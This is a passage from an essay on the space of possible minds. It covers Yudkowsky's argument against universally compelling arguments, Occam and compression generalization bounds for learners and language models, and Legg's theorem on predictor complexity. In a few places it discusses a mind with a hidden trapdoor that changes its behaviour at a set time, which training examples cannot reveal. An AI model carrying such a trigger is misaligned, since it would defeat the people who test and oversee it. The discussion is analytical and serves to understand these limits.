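The size of c depends on the alteration. The grey man acts at a set time, and 52 bits are enough to specify a microsecond within a century. The instructions for changing the output add more bits, and the number depends on the reference machine. A mind that responds to the argument rather than the clock has to recognise the argument. Storing the full text of a ten-page argument, at about 20,000 characters of 8 bits each, takes 160,000 bits, which is less than a millionth of a trillion-bit description. Someone could evade this check by rephrasing the argument, but a designer who knew where M represents the conclusion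 could block assent there instead. The shortest alteration makes the mind answer no to everything, though few people would be troubled that such a mind is hard to persuade.

A mind can also disagree without anything interfering with its reasoning. Yudkowsky gives the example of a reasoner who draws four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. By Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one to the number of red balls and two to the number of draws, the next ball is red with probability 5/7. Another reasoner can also follow Bayes's rule correctly and arrive at 2/7, because it started with a different prior belief about the barrel. For instance, it may have been certain that the barrel held six red and six white balls and that nobody puts balls back. After the five draws, two of the seven remaining balls would be red. Both reasoners see the same evidence and calculate correctly, and no argument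 from the five draws alone will make them agree.

### When the alteration doesn't work

The construction produces an exception to a claim about a set of minds only if the altered mind still belongs to the set. For example, every program of at most a trillion bits that correctly sorts any list of numbers into ascending order puts 2 before 10. There are an enormous number of these programs, since we can take a short one and attach almost a trillion bits of useless text in any combination. We can easily alter one of them to put 10 before 2, but it then no longer sorts correctly, so it isn't an exception to a claim about programs that do.

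Claims about rational minds may have the same structure. Suppose that a rational mind must have consistent beliefs and accept whatever it sees follows from them. A mind that accepts the premises of a valid argument, follows the proof and still rejects the conclusion is not rational in this sense, so the grey man has removed the rationality that the claim presupposes. We could alter the mind further so that it also rejects one of the premises. This restores consistency unless the conclusion is a logical truth, which can't be denied without contradiction. On this definition, an argument can compel every rational mind that follows it only if its conclusion is a logical truth.

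That leaves few compelling arguments about barrels, or about anything else we learn from experience. It also means that a defender of universal moral arguments would have to show that denying some moral principle involves a contradiction. As a comment on *No Universally Compelling Arguments* points out, Immanuel Kant believed that reason leads everyone who reasons well enough to one supreme moral principle. If denying that principle involved a contradiction, a mind altered to deny it would not be rational, and the construction would fail. Whether it does is a question in moral philosophy, and neither the number of minds nor the grey man helps to answer it.

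### Only rational minds, or only minds that someone builds

Several of Yudkowsky's first readers thought he had refuted a position nobody holds. One commenter on *No Universally Compelling Arguments* wrote that we meet irrational minds every day, and that the serious view is that some arguments would compel any sufficiently rational mind. Another reader replied that few people claim their arguments would convince everyone, but most present them as though they would.

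In the essay, Yudkowsky worries about people who think that nobody needs to program morality into an AI because any sufficiently advanced mind would discover it. Their claim covers only advanced minds, so a program that answers no to everything doesn't refute it. The altered mind is a better counterexample because it differs from the original on one conclusion and can be just as capable elsewhere. It refutes the claim if "advanced" refers to capabilities such as prediction and planning. If the word also covers moral insight, the altered mind may no longer count as advanced.

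A more recent comment on the essay draws on machine learning to make this distinction. An AI that performs general tasks needs an accurate, compressed model of the world, so given plenty of evidence that the sky is blue, it will tend to believe it. The commenter thinks arguments about such facts may well persuade all the minds we care about. Arguments for new values are different, because a mind judges them by the values it already has.

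We can see why by imagining a program in which one part predicts the results of each available action and another part scores those results. The program takes the action with the highest score. If we replace the scoring part, the predictions stay just as accurate. A moral argument is another input, and it changes the scoring only if the program is designed to let it. So a mind can be excellent at predicting and planning without being moved by any moral argument. This shows that such minds are possible, but not how common they are.

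Other readers objected that people will build an AI for a purpose, not pick a program at random. One commenter on *No Universally Compelling Arguments* predicts that programmers will give an AI assumptions and ways of arguing that they find acceptable, so it will reach conclusions they find acceptable. This is a fair reply to anyone who uses the number of possible programs to predict what will be built, since that number doesn't give the probability that a particular project will produce one of them. But it assumes that the builders succeed in giving the AI the assumptions they intended. If they make a mistake, the finished program may still fall within the huge set they were trying to avoid, and they can't rely on an argument to correct it afterwards. Yudkowsky mentions an AI that could review its own code and hand it back to the programmers if something is wrong, but the programmers also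 write the code that does the review, and could make mistakes there too.

In a comment on the same essay, Phil Goetz objects that Yudkowsky uses "mind" to mean something like any computable function, when it should mean a control program for an agent with goals in the real world. He says that the real world restricts which minds are possible, and that requiring a mind to look after itself and compete with others in an evolving society restricts them further. He suggests that sufficiently intelligent AIs may then vary less than humans do.

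That may be true, but the number of minds is no evidence either way. Suppose these requirements fixed a hundred billion of the trillion bits. There would still be 2^(900 billion) minds, and they might or might not all agree on a given question. To find out, we would have to know whether the requirements favour one answer. Accurate beliefs about food and danger would help an agent survive. It's harder to say which moral conclusions would, and the answer probably depends on the society in which the agent competes.

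### What counts as a mind

The trillion-bit figure counts strings, and most strings of that length are presumably not minds by any definition. *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* doesn't say which ones are. It includes humans in the space of minds and leaves out natural selection, which Yudkowsky classes as an optimisation process in a still larger space. He suspects that AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent with infinite computing power, also belongs outside the space of minds. A reader who noticed that the essay made these distinctions without defining "mind" proposed dropping the word.

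Mike Vassar's objection to the altered mind is about where a mind ends. He imagines a digital copy of himself connected to a voice-recognition system. Whenever someone asks whether the sky is blue, the system resets the copy to the state it was in after once hearing the question "is the sky green". The combination never gives the right answer, but Vassar would call only the copy a mind and consider the voice-recognition system external to it. By the same reasoning, the little grey man is not part of the mind whose transistor he changes, and that mind did accept the argument.

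This objection works against a device that someone has attached to an otherwise intact reasoner. It is harder to apply to the reasoner at the barrel, whose unusual prior is part of how it reasons about every ball. We can't remove the prior and find a mind underneath that agrees with Laplace. Yudkowsky similarly argues that people who try to strip away every assumption, hoping to reach an ideal philosopher who starts from nothing, would be left with a rock. Lewis Carroll's dialogue between Achilles and the tortoise shows this difficulty in logic. If a mind has no rule for getting from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q", adding the rule to its premises doesn't help, because it would need another rule to apply that premise.

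One could still define minds so that a given argument persuades all of them. A late comment on *No Universally Compelling Arguments* raises this possibility, and Yudkowsky had anticipated it in his first essay, where he complains about people who say that anything that doesn't do things their way is "by definition" not a mind. A definition can make a universal claim true, as the sorting programs show, and it can be useful if we can check whether something meets it without first asking whether the claim is true. For example, we might require a mind to predict well in a wide range of environments, then investigate whether all such minds accept some argument. If the definition simply requires a mind to accept the argument, there is nothing left to investigate. We would still need to know what the excluded programs do, because they would still run on the same computers.

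## How can learning theory prove something about every short hypothesis at once?

A large number of possible minds counts against a universal claim only if we can expect some of them to be exceptions. Learning theorists prove universal claims about how a program's performance on labelled examples relates to its performance on new ones. They do this by making each program so unlikely to be an exception that, even among 2^(10^12) programs, the chance of any exception is negligible.

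In *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg (2026) gives the example of a project that counts European seabass by photographing whatever swims past an underwater camera. Someone labels m of the photographs "seabass" or "not seabass", and a computer looks for a program that can label the rest. Learning theorists call such a program a hypothesis. Its training error is the fraction of the m labelled photographs it gets wrong, and its true error is the probability that it gets a new photograph wrong. We can calculate the training error, but the accuracy of the count depends on the true error.

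### A hypothesis chosen in advance

Suppose we pick a hypothesis before looking at any photographs. If the photographs are independent draws from a single probability distribution, Hoeffding's inequality gives

P(true error > training error + ε) ≤ exp(−2mε²),

whatever the distribution is. With 10,000 photographs and ε = 0.05, the right-hand side is exp(−50), about 2 in 10^22. We can also choose a probability of failure δ and solve for ε, which gives √(ln(1/δ) / (2m)). For 10,000 photographs and δ = 0.05, this gap is only 0.012.

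A learner, however, chooses the hypothesis after seeing the data, and tends to choose one that has been lucky. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares this to picking an archer for a competition by letting every candidate shoot once. A poor archer occasionally hits the bullseye, so if there are enough poor archers, one of them will probably be picked. If 1,000 programs label ten photographs by tossing coins, there is a 62% chance that at least one of them gets all ten right. Its training error is then 0, even though its true error is one half.

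### Dividing up the probability of failure

The union bound deals with this problem. It is the rule that the chance of at least one of several failures is at most the sum of their chances. If the failures never happen together, the two are equal, and any overlap makes the chance of at least one failure smaller than the sum. For N hypotheses, the probability that any of them has a true error more than ε above its training error is therefore at most

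N exp(−2mε²).

Setting this equal to δ gives a gap of √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)) for all N hypotheses at once. The gap depends on N only through ln N, which doubles when N is squared.

This version gives every hypothesis the same share of δ, which is impossible if there are infinitely many of them. Prefix-free descriptions allow unequal shares. Let |h| be the length in bits of the description of hypothesis h, and give h the share δ × 2^(−|h|). By the Kraft inequality, the shares add up to at most δ. Now choose a separate gap ε_h for each hypothesis so that its probability of failure equals its share:

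exp(−2m ε_h²) = δ × 2^(−|h|).

Taking logarithms gives 2m ε_h² = |h| ln 2 + ln(1/δ). So with probability at least 1 − δ over the m examples, every hypothesis h satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √((|h| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)).

Blumer and colleagues published an early version of this argument in 1987. Seldin calls the result the Occam's razor bound, after the principle that we should prefer simpler explanations. Some values for δ = 0.05 are:

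| Description length | Examples | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits | 10,000 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 bits | 10,000 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 bits | 10,000 | 0.59 |
| 1,000 bits | 1,000,000 | 0.02 |
| 1 trillion bits | 3.5 × 10^13 | 0.10 |

Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 takes about 35 examples per bit of description, and a gap of at most 0.01 takes about 3,500. When the description has as many bits as there are examples, the bound on the gap is larger than 0.5, the error rate of a coin toss, so it is useless.

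Hypotheses that label every training example correctly get a better guarantee. A hypothesis with true error ε gets all m examples right with probability (1 − ε)^m. Setting this equal to the hypothesis's share of δ gives a true error of at most 1 − (δ × 2^(−|h|))^(1/m). For a 1,000-bit hypothesis and 10,000 examples, this bound is about 0.07 instead of 0.19.

### A claim with two to the trillionth chances to fail

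The last row of the table concerns the set of minds that Yudkowsky cited when warning against universal claims. A prefix-free code has at most 2^(10^12) programs of a trillion bits or fewer, which is about 10^(301 billion). With 3.5 × 10^13 examples, the probability that any given program's true error is more than 0.1 above its training error is at most about 10^(−304 billion). The expected number of exceptions is therefore at most about 10^(−3 billion). With 3.4 × 10^13 examples, the same calculation proves nothing, because its bound on the expected number of exceptions has more than five billion digits.

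The earlier formula for the probability that a claim is true of all N minds assumed that the exceptions were independent. That isn't true here, because we test all the programs on the same photographs. The union bound holds anyway, so only the examples have to be independent.

The proof covers all these programs, although they have almost nothing in common. The claim holds even for programs that label every photograph wrongly, because their training error is as high as their true error. The claim would be false with only 10,000 examples. A trillion bits is enough to store a table of all 10,000 labels, so we can write one program that answers "seabass" for every photograph outside the table and another that answers "not seabass". Both have a training error of 0, but one of them must be wrong at least half the time on photographs outside the table.

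Very similar hypotheses tend to be lucky on the same samples, as Seldin remarks, so the richness of a set matters rather than the number of its members. A standard measure of richness is the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the hypotheses can label in every possible way. Labelling d inputs in all 2^d ways takes at least 2^d hypotheses. There are at most 2^n prefix-free programs of at most n bits, so their VC dimension is at most n. An infinite set can also have a finite VC dimension, and the set of all straight lines that divide a square in two is an example. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved in 1971 that a set of hypotheses has a guarantee of this kind, for every distribution, exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

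Sterkenburg gives the example of the curves sin(αx), which have infinite VC dimension even though α is their only adjustable number. For any d, these curves can separate some set of d points in every possible way, given the right α. To produce all 2^d labellings, α must take at least 2^d different values, and most of these need about d bits to write down, so a formula with one parameter can have a very long description.

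### What the guarantee requires

The examples have to be independent. If the camera took 10,000 pictures of one motionless fish, m would effectively be 1, and the bound on the gap would exceed 1 even for a 1-bit hypothesis.

The new cases must also come from the same distribution as the training examples. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2024) gives the example of blood oxygen levels, which are lower in people who live at high altitude. A program trained to diagnose a disease on records from a hospital at sea level may do much worse in a mountain city, and the bound doesn't limit how much worse. If all the training examples come from before time T, the bound also doesn't cover the mind with a trapdoor that opens at T, and adding the trapdoor leaves the training error unchanged.

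Finally, we have to fix the code before seeing the data. Suppose the labels of 10,000 examples are coin tosses, and we store them in a look-up table. A code fixed in advance needs at least about 10,000 bits for most such tables, and the bound for a hypothesis without training errors then gives a true error of at most about 0.5, the error of guessing. If we could see the labels first, we could design a code that describes this table in one bit. The square-root formula would then give a gap of 0.014, even though the table can't predict new coin tosses. The calculation fails because the hypothesis with the one-bit description now depends on the data, so Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply to it.

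The bound holds for any code chosen before seeing the data, so it depends less on the reference machine than claims about most minds do. If another machine adds 300 bits to a 1,000-bit description, the gap for 10,000 examples grows from 0.19 to 0.21. The choice of machine matters more for short descriptions, where adding 300 bits to a 10-bit description increases the gap from 0.02 to 0.10.

Sterkenburg warns that the probability 1 − δ applies before we draw the examples and doesn't automatically carry over to the hypothesis we end up with. Suppose we know that the labels are coin tosses, and a 1,000-bit program has a training error of 0.1 on 10,000 of them. Its true error is 0.5, so the bound has failed. Such failures happen for at most 5% of datasets, but because we know how the labels were produced, we can be certain that this is one of them. Without that knowledge, we can argue that either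 the bound holds or something unusual has happened, but that argument goes beyond the theorem.

### Bounds for language models

Language models seem far too large for such a guarantee. Their usual measure of error, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) treats whole documents as the examples, because tokens in the same document depend on one another. Modern models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. The Occam bound guarantees that the gap is smaller than the whole range of the loss only if the model can be described in at most 2.9 bits per document. With 200 parameters per document, that is one bit for every 70 parameters.

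The loss also has no upper limit, because a model can give the right token a probability close to zero. Hoeffding's inequality needs a limit, so Lotfi and colleagues mixed each prediction with a small share α of random guessing. The right token then gets a probability of at least α/V, where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, so the loss cannot exceed log(V/α).

To get models with short descriptions, the researchers started from random parameters and trained only a small set of numbers, which a fixed procedure expands into changes to all the parameters. Anyone with the procedure, the random starting point and these numbers can reconstruct the model. The bound uses the length of this description as an upper limit on the model's Kolmogorov complexity, so it remains valid even if a shorter description exists.

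The result was the first bound for language models that is better than random guessing, and it covered models with more than 800 million parameters. Larger models got better bounds, so Lotfi and colleagues concluded that larger models are not simply better at repeating their training data. But their models were unusual because they were built for compression, and some of the same researchers later wrote that compression this extreme severely harms performance.

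That analysis comes from *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025). It builds on *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), which made m far larger by treating tokens, rather than documents, as the examples. Tokens are not independent, but we can compare the loss on each token with the expected loss over the tokens that could have followed the same text. Given that text, the difference is zero on average. Inequalities similar to Hoeffding's apply to sums of such differences without requiring independence.

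Finzi and colleagues consider models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the best ratio for a given amount of computation. If we round each parameter to 3 bits, the description has 3/20 of a bit per training token, or about 0.1 nats. (A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, they estimate the gap as follows:

| Source of the gap | Nats per token |
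|---|---|
| Description length per token × loss of random guessing | 1.2 |
| Mixing in random guesses | 0.5 |
| Rounding the parameters | 0.1 |
| Variation of the loss between tokens | 0.03 |
| Total | 1.8 |

The training loss in this example is about 2 nats, which corresponds to choosing among 7 equally likely tokens. The guaranteed loss is about 3.8 nats, which corresponds to choosing among 45. That is much worse than the training loss, but still far better than guessing randomly among 50,000 tokens, which gives a loss of about 11 nats.

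The largest term would be about 2.6 nats if it grew with the square root of the description length per token, as in the Occam bound. Finzi and colleagues made it proportional to that length itself by accounting for how little the loss varies. The bound improves in a similar way for hypotheses that make no training errors.

The bound was tested on Pythia, a family of models with public training data and intermediate versions, with the parameters rounded to 4 bits. The largest model, with 12 billion parameters, was left out because the rounding failed. Among the others, the bound improved with size, while the training loss, the variation of the loss, and the increase in loss from rounding all fell. The two largest terms in the bound did not fall, because the number of bits per training token stayed the same.

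A different way of measuring description length suggests that these terms may fall too. A sender and a receiver start with the same untrained model. The sender uses it to encode the first token, both train their copies on that token, and they repeat this for the rest of the text. The receiver then has the whole text and the trained model. Subtracting the bits needed to encode the text with the trained model from the total bits sent gives an estimate of how much information the model contains. For Pythia, this estimate grew roughly with the square root of the number of parameters. It was larger than the 4-bit count for all the models tested, but the trends cross at 20 to 30 billion parameters. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that one of the two quantities in the subtraction is only an estimate, so this result is weaker than the bound that counts parameters.

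The stronger bound applies only to the rounded model with random guesses mixed in, and only to new tokens that follow passages from the training text. When a model writes a long answer, each new token follows the model's own earlier words, which may look quite different from those passages. Finzi and colleagues suggest that bounding the quality of what a model writes may be more relevant.

### Should a learner prefer the shorter hypothesis?

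The gap grows with |h|, so the bound seems to give a reason to prefer short hypotheses. A learner could choose the hypothesis with the smallest sum of training error and gap. With 10,000 examples, it would choose a 100-bit hypothesis with a training error of 0.12, whose sum is 0.18, over a 1,000-bit hypothesis with a training error of 0.02, whose sum is 0.21. A textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David presents this rule as a formal justification of Occam's razor. But as Sterkenburg points out, they correct themselves a page later and say that no hypothesis inherently generalises better than another.

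Suppose we swap the descriptions of the two hypotheses before drawing any data. The hypothesis with a training error of 0.02 then has a 100-bit description, and its sum is 0.08. The other hypothesis has a sum of 0.31, so the rule makes the opposite choice, even though nothing about the fish has changed. Both codes give valid bounds.

The hypotheses don't have to be simple either. If we choose a thousand programs of a billion bits each in advance and consider only those, the gap for 10,000 examples is 0.02. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) quotes Judea Pearl's 1978 remark that the simplicity of the individual hypotheses is "only incidental". The guarantee depends on how few hypotheses there are, or on how large a share of δ each one gets. Short descriptions matter because any code has only a few of them. If a hypothesis has a short description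 under a code fixed in advance, then someone singled it out before seeing the data.

Sterkenburg still thinks that learning theory justifies trading some fit for simplicity. He treats simplicity as a property of a set of hypotheses and measures it by VC dimension, which doesn't depend on how we describe the hypotheses. A learner who wants a guarantee for a very rich set should divide it into a sequence of smaller sets, and accept a hypothesis from a richer set only if it fits the data sufficiently better. The argument relies on what Grünwald calls luckiness, not on the world being simple. The learner gains a lot if a good hypothesis comes early in the sequence and loses little if it doesn't. One of Sterkenburg's examples has 100 nested sets with VC dimensions from 1 to 100. Compared with treating the whole collection as one set, this approach gives a guarantee that is about twice as tight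 if the best hypothesis is in the 25th set, and about 2% worse if it is only in the last.

The same reasoning works for programs. Suppose we have ten million examples and allow programs of up to a million bits. If we divide δ equally among the programs, each has a gap of 0.19. If we weight them by length instead, a 1,000-bit program has a gap of about 0.006. A million-bit program needs some 40 extra bits to mark where it ends, which increases its gap by less than 0.00001. So a code that favors short programs barely increases the gap for the rest, but the same is true of a code that favors any other small set of hypotheses.

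Sterkenburg argues that an unlucky learner will probably notice. The gap between training error and true error is small for the early sets, so if their hypotheses have high training errors, their true errors are probably high too, and the learner can start again with a different sequence. The philosopher John Norton holds that a preference for simplicity works only as a stand-in for facts about the subject, such as which curves a physical process tends to produce. Sterkenburg answers that a strategy can be sensible without those facts, even though it works better when the sequence matches them.

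A weak point in his argument, which he partly concedes, is that he hasn't proved a learner must trade fit for simplicity to get such guarantees. He mentions cross-validation, which tests hypotheses on data held back from training, as a possible exception. Held-back data is a good check on a finished hypothesis. If we set aside 10,000 examples and test only that hypothesis on them, the gap is 0.012 whether the hypothesis has a hundred bits or a trillion. This doesn't help us find a good hypothesis, and if we test a thousand candidates on the same examples, we need the union bound again. But someone with plenty of data and only a few candidates has little need to prefer short ones.

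### Networks that fit their data perfectly

Neural networks pose a further difficulty because many fit their training data perfectly and still do well on new data. Sterkenburg and colleagues begin with a 2017 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who replaced the labels of a standard image collection with random ones. The networks learned the random labels almost perfectly but could not predict new ones. With the real labels, the same networks made few errors on both training and test images, and they did nearly as well without the usual techniques for limiting complexity. A guarantee that covers everything such a network can learn must also hold when the labels are random, so it can't explain the good results with the real ones.

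The Occam bound avoids this problem because it gives each hypothesis its own gap, which depends on the length of its description. A network that has learned m random yes-or-no labels contains about m bits of information about them, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for it, but a network that has learned real labels may have a much shorter description. The experiment is a stronger objection to bounds that set one gap for a whole set of hypotheses than to compression bounds.

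Noisy labels are harder to deal with. Suppose a random 10% of the labels are wrong, in both the training data and new data. Even the best hypothesis then has a true error of 0.1, so a network with no training errors must have a gap of at least 0.1 between its training error and its true error. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that more data cannot reduce this gap. The compression bound is even higher, because a program needs about 0.469m bits to reproduce the errors among m labels, as calculated earlier. For hypotheses with no training errors, the bound cannot fall below 1 − 2^(−0.469), or about 0.28, however large m is. If such a network has a true error close to 0.1, the bound doesn't explain why.

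Several machine-learning researchers have proposed another explanation, that training tends to find the simplest of the many networks that fit the data perfectly. Mikhail Belkin describes the preferred solution as the smoothest and calls this a very pure form of Occam's razor. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a co-author of the bounds for language models, argues that neural networks combine great flexibility with a bias towards low Kolmogorov complexity. He supports this partly with a bound that weights hypotheses by length.

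Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this uses the name of Occam's razor without the theorem that used to support it. The classical theorems link good generalisation to the simplicity of a set of hypotheses, whereas the new explanation concerns the simplicity of individual networks, which depends on the code. They discuss compression bounds as a possible reply. Such a bound is tight only if networks that fit the data also have short descriptions under a code chosen in advance, and whether they do depends on the data. In an earlier paper on image recognition, Lotfi and colleagues attributed these short descriptions to the large amount of structure in real datasets. The critics think this assumption itself needs an explanation.

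I think the objection shows that compression bounds don't explain why a network generalizes, but it doesn't undermine them as guarantees. The bound holds for every distribution, including those without any structure, and we find out whether it is tight by compressing the network. If we can compress it enough, we have good evidence that this network will do well on new data of the same kind, even if we don't know why such a short description exists. The no-free-lunch theorems rule out an explanation that works for all possible data.

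An explanation for particular kinds of data may still be possible. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss a proposal by Batterman and Woodward that networks succeed on photographs because photographs have characteristic statistical patterns that these networks are good at finding. The preference for simple functions may not help with every kind of data. Teney and colleagues found that in a standard type of network, this preference is close to ideal for classifying images but poorly suited to data in tables.

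## Must a program that predicts every simple sequence itself be complex?

A program that learns can handle far more than its description contains, because its observations supply the missing information. But Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that no short program can learn to predict every sequence that follows a simple rule.

The predictors read the first n bits of an infinite sequence and guess the next one. They have unlimited time, memory and data, but they must give an answer after any string of bits. Each sequence is computable, meaning that some program prints it bit by bit, forever. The complexity K(ω) of a sequence ω is the length of the shortest such program.

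A predictor p learns to predict the sequence x₁x₂x₃… if there is a position m after which it makes no more errors:

p(x₁…xₙ) = xₙ₊₁ for every n ≥ m.

This standard is lenient because it allows any finite number of errors. A predictor that is wrong a trillion times and then always right has learned the sequence, even if nobody knows when the errors will end. A predictor that keeps making one error in every trillion guesses has not learned it, because its errors never stop.

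By this standard, some very simple predictors learn very complex sequences. A program that always predicts 0 learns any sequence that starts with a billion random bits and continues with zeros. Another short program finds the shortest block whose repetition matches the sequence so far and predicts that the repetition will continue. If the sequence repeats a random block of a billion bits, this program makes no errors after the first two billion bits, although printing the sequence takes a program of about a billion bits.

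Every computable sequence has a predictor about as complex as the sequence. The predictor counts the symbols it has seen, runs the program for the sequence until the program prints the next one, and guesses that symbol.

### A sequence that contradicts every guess

No predictor learns all computable sequences. Given any predictor p, we can ask for its guess before it has seen anything and write down the opposite. We then show p that symbol, ask for its next guess, and write down the opposite again. If we continue in this way, p is wrong every time. Here are three predictors and the sequences that contradict them:

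| Predictor | Sequence |
|---|---|
| Always guess 0 | 11111111… |
| Guess 0 first, then repeat the last symbol | 10101010… |
| Guess 0 twice, then repeat the symbol two places back | 11001100… |

A program can print the contradicting sequence by running p on the symbols so far, printing the opposite of its guess and starting again. It consists of p and a few fixed instructions, so

K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c,

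where c is the length of those instructions and doesn't depend on p. The sequence never breaks off, because a predictor must always answer.

Predictors that give probabilities also fail. The program can print whichever symbol p gives the lower probability, so p never gives the right symbol a probability above one half, or only slightly above if the program has to estimate it. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) measures this failure by the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that p gave to the actual symbol. By this measure, p's loss is at least one bit per symbol, while a predictor that follows the rule for the sequence has no loss. After a million symbols, p's total loss is at least a million bits greater than that of a predictor whose program is barely longer than its own.

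### Putnam, Carnap and Dawid

The philosopher Hilary Putnam used this argument in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, a project to define how strongly a body of evidence confirms a hypothesis. Putnam thought a correct definition would amount to the design of a "cleverest possible" learning machine. He set two conditions for such a machine, as Sterkenburg explains in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*. If the observations follow a computable rule, the machine must eventually give the rule's next instance a probability above one half and keep it there. It must also be possible to compute how many more confirming instances would raise the probability above one half.

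Later versions of the argument replace the second condition with a stronger one, that the machine can compute its probabilities. The contradiction then has a short proof. We compute the machine's probability that the next object has some property, such as being red, and give the object that property exactly when the probability is at most one half. The resulting sequence follows a computable rule, but the machine never gives the correct next outcome a probability above one half.

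Putnam gave the example of a computable rule that the objects at prime-numbered positions are red. He argued that scientists could establish this law with their existing methods, so any adequate account of those methods has to cover it. Carnap replied that no physicist would seriously consider such a law. He wanted to require success only for laws in which each observation depends on a fixed number of the observations just before it. The same disagreement arises over Legg's theorem, because its practical importance depends on which sequences we need a predictor to learn.

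Putnam also believed that scientists have a method that meets both conditions. People propose hypotheses over time, and scientists accept the earliest proposal that fits all the data so far. If someone proposes the true hypothesis, scientists will eventually accept it and keep it. Sterkenburg objects that this is a general scheme rather than a specific method, and that Carnap's approach looks just as good when described at the same level of generality. If a program supplies the proposals, the scheme becomes a computable predictor, and the sequence that contradicts it follows a rule that the program never proposes.

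The statistician Philip Dawid reached a similar conclusion about forecasting in 1985. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 30% of the days for which she announces a 30% chance of rain. Dawid noted that every forecasting system is miscalibrated on some sequences, and wrote that there is "no universal algorithm" for induction. Oakes (1985) gave a simple way to construct such sequences. The actual chance of rain is set 50 percentage points higher than the forecast when the forecast is at most 50%, and 50 points lower when it is above 50%. On days with a 30% forecast, it rains 80% of the time.

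According to Legg, Dawid also remarked that a forecasting system for a whole family of distributions must be more complex than any system for one member of the family. But Dawid didn't use a precise measure of complexity or ask how complex the difficult sequences are. Once we know that the contradicting sequence is at most c bits more complex than the predictor, we can work out how complex a general predictor has to be.

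### How long the predictor must be

Since no predictor can learn all computable sequences, we might settle for one that learns all the simple ones. Suppose p learns every sequence of complexity at most n. It doesn't learn the sequence ω that contradicts it, so K(ω) must be greater than n. We also know that K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c. Therefore

K(p) > n − c.

If the instructions for contradicting a predictor take 500 bits, a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to a million bits must be longer than 999,500 bits. Unlimited computing time and data don't change this. With the same instructions, any predictor of 10,000 bits fails to learn some sequence that a program of at most 10,500 bits can generate.

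Legg applies the result to agents that learn to earn rewards, because they have to predict which actions will earn them. For example, an environment could give one point for each correct guess about a sequence. An agent that eventually earns every available point in all simple environments would have to learn all simple sequences, so its program would have to be long too.

### A predictor that stores one number

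We could try to approach this lower bound with a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n by running all programs of at most n bits, discarding those whose output doesn't match the observations, and following one that is left. But some programs print a few symbols and then run forever without printing another. The predictor may never make a prediction if it waits for them, and it may ignore a slow but correct program if it stops waiting too early.

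Legg solves this by building in a single number h, the number of programs that print forever. After seeing k symbols, the predictor runs all the programs in parallel until h of them have each printed k + 1 symbols. It then looks for an output that begins with the k observed symbols and predicts the symbol that follows them. If two matching outputs disagree on that symbol, it follows the program that comes first alphabetically. If no output matches, it gives a fixed answer.

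The wait always ends, because h programs print forever. In the early rounds, some of the programs that reach k + 1 symbols in time may later stop printing. But there are only finitely many of those, so after some round none of them reaches k + 1 symbols, and the h programs that do are exactly the ones that print forever. Any two different sequences among their outputs differ at some position, so the predictor eventually sees enough symbols to tell them all apart. From then on, every output that matches the symbols seen so far is the observed sequence, and the predictor makes no more errors.

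There are fewer than 2^(n+1) programs of at most n bits, so h has at most n + 1 binary digits. Marking where the number ends takes about 2 log₂(n + 1) more bits. When n is a million, the predictor needs 1,000,041 bits plus some fixed instructions, so the lower bound is nearly tight.

The mind that decided halting for all programs of at most a billion bits relied on a similar stored number. No general method computes that number or h, so we know that this predictor exists but can't write it down for large n.

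### Why the lower bound is not a count

In the earlier counting arguments, most behaviours had no short program because there were too few short programs to produce them all. Here, every sequence that p has to learn has a short program by definition. There are fewer than 2^(n+1) of these sequences, and a single predictor can learn infinitely many, so comparing the number of sequences with the number of predictors doesn't rule out a short predictor that learns them all.

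The proof of the lower bound constructs, for each predictor p, a sequence that p fails to learn. Anyone who has p can start printing that sequence. This is an advantage over counting, which shows that hard cases exist without identifying one.

But the proof gives little information about how common such failures are. A small change to Legg's predictor shows that they can be rare. The modified predictor stores only an approximation h′ that is at most h and at least 99.9999% of it. When n is a million, about 20 bits are enough for the leading digits of h′, another 20 for its size, and about 20 more for n. The predictor now waits until h′ programs have each printed k + 1 symbols.

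Only programs that print forever get past a certain round. After that, at most one in a million of them is missing when the predictor makes its guess, and the guess is correct for all the others. This predictor consists of fixed instructions and about 60 bits, rather than about a million bits. It doesn't necessarily learn 99.9999% of the sequences in Legg's sense, because different programs may be missing in different rounds, and each absence can cause another error. Almost all of the million bits come from requiring the predictor to eventually stop making errors on every simple sequence.

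### One sequence for all short predictors

A sequence that contradicts one predictor may be easy for another. The program that always answers 0 is wrong about every term of 1111…, but the program that always answers 1 predicts the sequence perfectly. Legg therefore proves the stronger result that, for every n, there is a sequence that no predictor shorter than n bits can learn, even though the sequence's complexity exceeds n by at most a small multiple of log₂ n plus a constant.

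To construct the sequence, we first combine all the short predictors into one. The combined predictor stores the number of programs shorter than n bits that are valid predictors. In each round, it runs all the short programs on every string up to the current length until that many of them have answered on every string. From some round on, these are exactly the valid predictors. The combined predictor copies the guess of whichever of these programs has made the fewest errors so far. We then choose each term of the sequence to differ from the combined predictor's guess.

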